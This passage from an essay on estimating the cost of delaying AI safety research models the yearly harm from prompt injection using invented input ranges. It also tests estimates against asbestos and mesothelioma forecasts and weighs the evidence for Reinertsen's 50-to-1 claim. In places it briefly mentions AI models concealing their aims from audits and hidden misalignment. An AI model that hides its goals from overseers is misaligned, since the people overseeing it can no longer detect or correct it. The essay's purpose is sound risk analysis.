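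A funder could still publish its inputs and ranges, as the NRC did, so that others could correct them. If the ranges for two problems overlap almost completely, the best way to choose between them may be by how long each would take to solve, since people can usually tell a three-month project from a three-year one.

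## Testing whether an estimate can be believed

The cost of a year's delay in solving prompt injection is the product of at least four uncertain numbers: exposure, frequency, the average loss, and the share of the harm that a remedy would prevent once some attackers have switched to other methods. The table gives each number an invented range, close to the ones used earlier, and the estimator is 90 percent sure that the true value lies within that range. With every input at its middle value, the cost is $240 million.

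| Input | Range | High ÷ low | Cost of delay if only this input varies ($ million) | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harm prevented | 20 to 80% | 4 | 120 to 480 | 4% |
| Exposed tasks a year | 3.2 to 32 billion | 10 | 77 to 768 | 11% |
| Harmful incidents per million tasks | 0.1 to 10 | 100 | 24 to 2,400 | 43% |
| Average loss | $6,000 to $600,000 | 100 | 24 to 2,400 | 43% |

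Multiplying the four spans gives about 400,000. But if the errors are independent and each input follows a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm follows a bell curve), the spans can be combined on a logarithmic scale, as in the estimate of present harm. This gives √(0.6² + 1² + 2² + 2²) = 3.06, or a combined span of about 10^3.06 ≈ 1,100. Under these assumptions, the cost of delay is between about $7 million and $8 billion.

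The last column shows each input's share of the variance on the logarithmic scale. Frequency and average loss account for about 85 percent of it, so they are the inputs most worth measuring. Knowing the exact share of harm prevented would narrow the overall span only from about 1,100 to 1,000. Narrowing the average loss to a tenfold range would cut it to about 330.

All this assumes that the inputs are independent. But attack frequency and loss per attack may rise together, for example if agents with access to bank accounts attract more attacks and lose more in each one. A correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of frequency and loss would widen the span to about 4,500. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes two tools for such cases. Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each input thousands of times and records the results, and copulas are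 functions that specify how the inputs vary together.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

The $240 million estimate is a median, so the true cost is equally likely to be above or below it. An expected cost is a mean, which for a lognormal distribution is the median times e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. With σ at about 2.14, the mean is about ten times the median, or $2.4 billion. The $240 million estimate would understate the harm by about $7.9 billion if it were 34 times too low, but overstate it by only $233 million if it were 34 times too high.

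The true cost has an 86 percent chance of being below this mean. As with fat-tailed losses, most of the mean, about 69 percent, comes from the highest 5 percent of possible values. If costs above $8 billion were impossible, the mean would fall to about $775 million. The earlier central estimate of $600 million for the yearly harm from prompt injection is also a median, and on the same assumptions the mean harm would be about $5 billion.

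### Varying the inputs and asking other people

The simplest test is to change one input at a time, as in the table's fourth column. An estimator can test assumptions the same way. *Update of predictions of mortality from pleural mesothelioma in the Netherlands* (Segura, Burdorf and Looman, 2003) forecasts deaths from a cancer that asbestos causes, usually decades after a person breathes it in. The forecast is about 12,400 deaths among men in 2000–2028, assuming that the risk drops sharply for those born after 1957. Without that assumption, it is nearly 15,000.

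A sensitivity test covers only the changes that someone thinks of making. An older forecast, which used death records only up to 1993, gave about 22,000. A reader's letter, *Predictions of mortality from mesothelioma* (2016), attributes the difference to the decline in asbestos use, which the new forecast took into account. But the version with no drop in risk was also far below 22,000, so the five extra years of records probably explain most of the difference.

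Other people may think of different ones if they write down their answers before hearing anyone else's. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine security experts how much AI would help attackers in one scenario. The experts gave estimates, discussed their differences and then estimated again, a procedure called a Delphi study. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1.

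Asking each expert for a single best guess also loses information. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each spread 100 points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Two experts might both consider "substantial" harm most likely, while one gives 10 points to catastrophe and the other none. Those 10 points could account for most of the expected loss in the first expert's estimate.

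The estimators also have to be actually independent. Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and the simulated experts' estimates of harm were less uncertain than the humans' and often lower. Ten simulated experts running on one language model may share its mistakes, like insurers who rely on the same commercial model. Separate groups of humans can reveal more disagreement, as with the two-decade gap between forecasts of capable AI.

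### Checking against what happened

An estimate of present harm should be consistent with the harm people have already seen. The 737 MAX estimate would have failed this test, because the aircraft's record was about 30 to 40 times worse than the estimate implied.

Some harm can't be counted even after it has happened. Doctors cannot tell a lung cancer caused by asbestos from one caused by smoking, so Van der Bij, Vermeulen and colleagues (2016), in *Expected number of asbestos-related lung cancers in the Netherlands*, had to use three models to estimate how many cases asbestos caused. Harm from prompt injection is hard to count for the same reason when a company finds that somebody has stolen its data but can't tell how.

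To make an estimate of future harm testable, the estimator can publish a forecast that could turn out wrong. *The European mesothelioma epidemic* (Peto, Decarli and colleagues, 1999) predicted that yearly mesothelioma deaths among men in Western Europe would rise from 5,000 in 1998 to about 9,000 around 2018, and total about 250,000 over 35 years. Four of the five forecasters later helped check the forecast. *The Mesothelioma epidemic in Western Europe* (Pelucchi, Malvezzi and colleagues, 2004) found that deaths in the late 1990s were below the forecast by 2.3 percent in Germany, 6.4 percent in Italy and 11.4 percent in France.

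Those errors matter more than their size suggests because they were largest among the youngest men, whose later deaths would make up much of the long-run total. Pelucchi and colleagues concluded that the estimate of 250,000 deaths was probably too high. They could tell after five years because the original model predicted deaths by country, age and period as well as in total.

A claim that a year's delay adds 3 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe can't be tested this way, because one catastrophe, or none, is compatible with almost any probability. Its author can instead publish predictions about earlier steps, such as how often audits will find a model concealing its aims. Suppose an estimate implies that, on average, five such cases will become public next year. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none is under 1 percent, so a year without any would be good evidence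 against the estimate. The author would have to say beforehand how many cases companies are likely to keep secret, to avoid being able to blame secrecy for any low count afterward.

### The value at which the decision changes

A very uncertain estimate can still settle a decision. Suppose a funder could bring the prompt injection remedy forward by a year for $2 million. The estimated value of that year ranges from $7 million to $8 billion, with only about a 1 percent chance that it is less than $2 million. The funder should pay, and more precise inputs would not change that decision.

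If the price is $500 million, the same range doesn't settle whether to buy the year. The purchase is a waste if judged by the median and a bargain if judged by the mean. There is about a 37 percent chance that the year is worth more than it costs. A funder who goes by expected value would pay, but that decision would depend heavily on the most extreme losses.

In this case, knowing the true cost of delay beforehand would be worth about $230 million on average, because the funder could keep the $500 million whenever a year of delay would cost less than that. No study would provide perfect knowledge, but one that cost a few million dollars and narrowed the range for frequency or average loss would probably be worthwhile, as long as it didn't delay the remedy for long.

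The earlier choice between starting with prompt injection and starting with hidden misalignment does not depend much on the estimate of present harm. If the prompt injection remedy saved 30 times as much as assumed, starting with hidden misalignment would still be better for any catastrophe costing more than about $1.4 trillion, and extinction would be far worse than that. The length of the research matters more, as the ten-year case showed, so an estimator should check that first.

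### What a 28-year delay cost

Once a hazard is understood, researchers can estimate how much harm delay caused. Gee and Greenberg report in *Asbestos* that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, it would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims and saved 41 billion guilders (about €19 billion) in building and compensation costs. That averages about 1,200 victims for each year of delay.

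The average is misleading for any particular year. Segura and colleagues note that Dutch asbestos use was already very small after 1984, so the last years of delay probably did little harm. If nearly all the harm came from the first 19 years, the average for those years is about 1,800.

The total of 34,000 may also be too high. It comes from a 1999 study for Greenpeace Netherlands, which had campaigning reasons to want a large number, and the study predates the 44 percent cut in the Dutch mesothelioma forecast. The delay would still have been very harmful if the true total were half that.

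Gee and Greenberg wrote their chapter for a collection of 14 case studies published in 2001. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second volume, explains that the first examined whether people could have acted early enough to prevent harm. The agency chose well-known hazards whose effects people understood by then. Like the studies of successful cancer drugs, such a collection can't show how many early warnings were false alarms.

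### Could anyone have estimated it in 1965?

By then the evidence of serious harm was strong. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll had found ten times the expected rate of lung cancer among long-term workers at an English asbestos factory. In 1960 researchers in South Africa traced 45 of 47 mesothelioma cases to asbestos exposure. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause. That year Irving Selikoff reported that 339 of 392 American workers with at least 20 years' exposure had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, and that lung cancer was seven times as common as normal.

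An analyst could have used this to calculate a minimum number of deaths. Suppose a country had 20,000 such workers and a normal lifetime risk of dying from lung cancer of 3 percent (both figures are invented). At seven times that risk, 21 percent of the workers would die of it, which is 3,600 more deaths than normal. This is a minimum because it leaves out deaths from mesothelioma and deaths among people with less exposure.

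The full toll would have been much harder to estimate. Only 65 Dutch men died of mesothelioma in 1969. Multiplying that by 28 years of delay gives 1,820 deaths, far too low a figure because those men had breathed in the dust decades earlier. Deaths among Dutch men rose to 265 a year by 1998, and *The expected burden of mesothelioma mortality in Great Britain* reports that British deaths rose about 12-fold between 1968 and 2001. Nobody in 1965 knew how much asbestos people would use, or how dangerous lower levels of dust were.

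Gee and Greenberg call this last problem the "latency lacuna". Factories kept reducing their dust, so evidence about past conditions never quite applied to current ones. People could always argue that the danger was over, and nobody could check for another 20 to 40 years. AI developers face a faster version of this problem, because they may replace a model before anyone has understood how it misbehaved.

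Even so, a minimum estimate could have informed the decision. In 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* opposed a complete ban, arguing that "asbestos can save more lives than it can possibly endanger", but it offered little evidence. One old claim was that asbestos could have prevented 95 percent of the 2,216 deaths in theatre fires worldwide in the 1870s and 1880s, or about 105 a year. Adding up the lives saved across all its uses, including brake linings, would have raised the question of whether substitutes could do the same job. Many American oil refineries had used one substitute, mineral wool, for insulation since the 1940s and 1950s.

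A careful estimate in 1965 would therefore have had a wide range and might well have missed the eventual toll. It could still have justified much stricter controls, and probably a ban wherever a substitute existed.

### The case against using numbers

Critics of such estimates say that a calculation can make a guess look like a measurement. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures yet. Experts' inputs can also be biased in predictable ways. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* gives the example of an expert who overestimates a risk because of a recent, widely reported failure.

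People can also easily adjust the inputs until they get the answer they want. Doubling all four middle values in the prompt injection table raises the estimate from $240 million to $3.8 billion, with every input still within its range. Black Swan Farming concedes that people using simpler scoring systems adjust the numbers to match their gut feeling. They could do the same with a cost of delay.

The history of asbestos supports a third criticism, that nobody can estimate the harm from a mechanism they don't know about. An estimate made in the early 1950s would probably have left out mesothelioma. Even known dangers can combine unexpectedly. According to Gee and Greenberg, asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 5 and smoking alone by 10, but the two together multiplied it by more than 50. Adding the separate effects would have given about 15.

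Governments can also act without a numerical estimate. When Canada challenged France's asbestos ban, the World Trade Organization's appeal body ruled in 2001 that qualitative evidence of risk is enough, without a quantitative assessment. But governments still need to compare harms and costs. Gee and Greenberg favour assuming that exposure to a carcinogen is unsafe until there is good evidence otherwise, but they also want the benefits of prevention to be significant in relation to its cost.

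### The 50-to-1 claim

Defenders of such estimates reply that people who refuse to calculate still have to choose, and that intuition is worse than calculation. The defenders' favourite evidence is Donald Reinertsen's claim that intuitive estimates of the cost of delay within one team "typically" differ by a factor of 50.

The 50-to-1 figure appears in an undated interview with Anders Sixtensson of the consultancy Softhouse. Reinertsen doesn't say how many teams took part, how large they were or how often the gap was that wide. Mik + One's *Episode 12* describes him as the president of a consulting firm who taught executive courses at Caltech for 15 years. Another of his statistics, on how fully managers use their staff's time, came from surveys in those courses, according to Harvard Business Review's *Six Myths of Product Development* (2012), which he co-wrote. The 50-to-1 figure may have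 a similar origin, but the interview contains no data that anyone could check.

One informal repetition gave a similar result. Yuval Yeret's *Cost of Delay: Don Reinertsen's Intuition Exercise* describes a 2014 workshop at a company that makes hardware and software. Yeret told the group that a project should earn about $16 million over its life and asked what a month's delay would cost. The answers ranged from zero to $16 million, but most were between $150,000 and $2 million, so even within that narrower range the highest figure was about 13 times the lowest.

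The extreme answers came from different assumptions about the customers. The person who said $16 million thought the company might miss its only chance to sell the product. Whoever said zero expected sales to start slowly anyway and thought staff could keep customers happy in the meantime. Asking for a number usefully brought out this disagreement, but we learn little from it about how accurate anyone's intuition was.

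The ratio between the highest and lowest answers also tends to grow with the number of people who answer. If guesses follow a lognormal distribution and the ratio is typically 50 to 1 among ten people, it would be about 19 to 1 among five people from the same group and about 115 to 1 among twenty.

Still, if two people's answers to the same question differ by a factor of 50, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of seven or more. The claim doesn't show that calculating gets closer to the truth. Reinertsen says teams are surprised by how much they agree after doing the calculation, but they could agree on a wrong answer. A proper test would compare guesses and calculations with losses that researchers measured later. Such measurements exist in business. *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* found that 101 firms lost an average of 5.25 percent of their market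 value when they announced that a product would be late.

The defenders' claim about accuracy is therefore weakly supported, and in AI safety a calculated range can be much wider than 50 to 1. Their better argument is that other people can correct a written calculation. Murray and colleagues publish their uncertain figures so that experts can identify exactly where they disagree, which is difficult if one person calls a risk "high" and another calls it "moderate". Unknown mechanisms can still make both calculated and intuitive estimates wrong.

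### Signs of a bad estimate

- It has more digits than the evidence supports. Someone who puts the cost of delay for prompt injection at $237.6 million, when it could be $7 million or $8 billion, has probably not thought about the range.
- It leaves out a harm that people already know about. Britain's 1969 limit on asbestos dust took no account of cancer.
- It counts only the survivors. When Gee visited British asbestos factories in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers pointed to the healthy retired colleagues who came to the annual pensioners' party. Those who had died or were too ill to come were easy to forget.
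- The people who made it have a stake in the answer, and no outsider has checked it. Three in-house investigations at the asbestos company Turner Brothers found no evidence of lung cancer among its workers, and the company doctor admitted to knowing nothing about statistics. The directors later tried to suppress Doll's findings.
- Nothing could count against it. If an analyst treats every AI incident as proof of misalignment and every quiet year as proof that the misalignment is well hidden, no evidence will ever lower the estimate.
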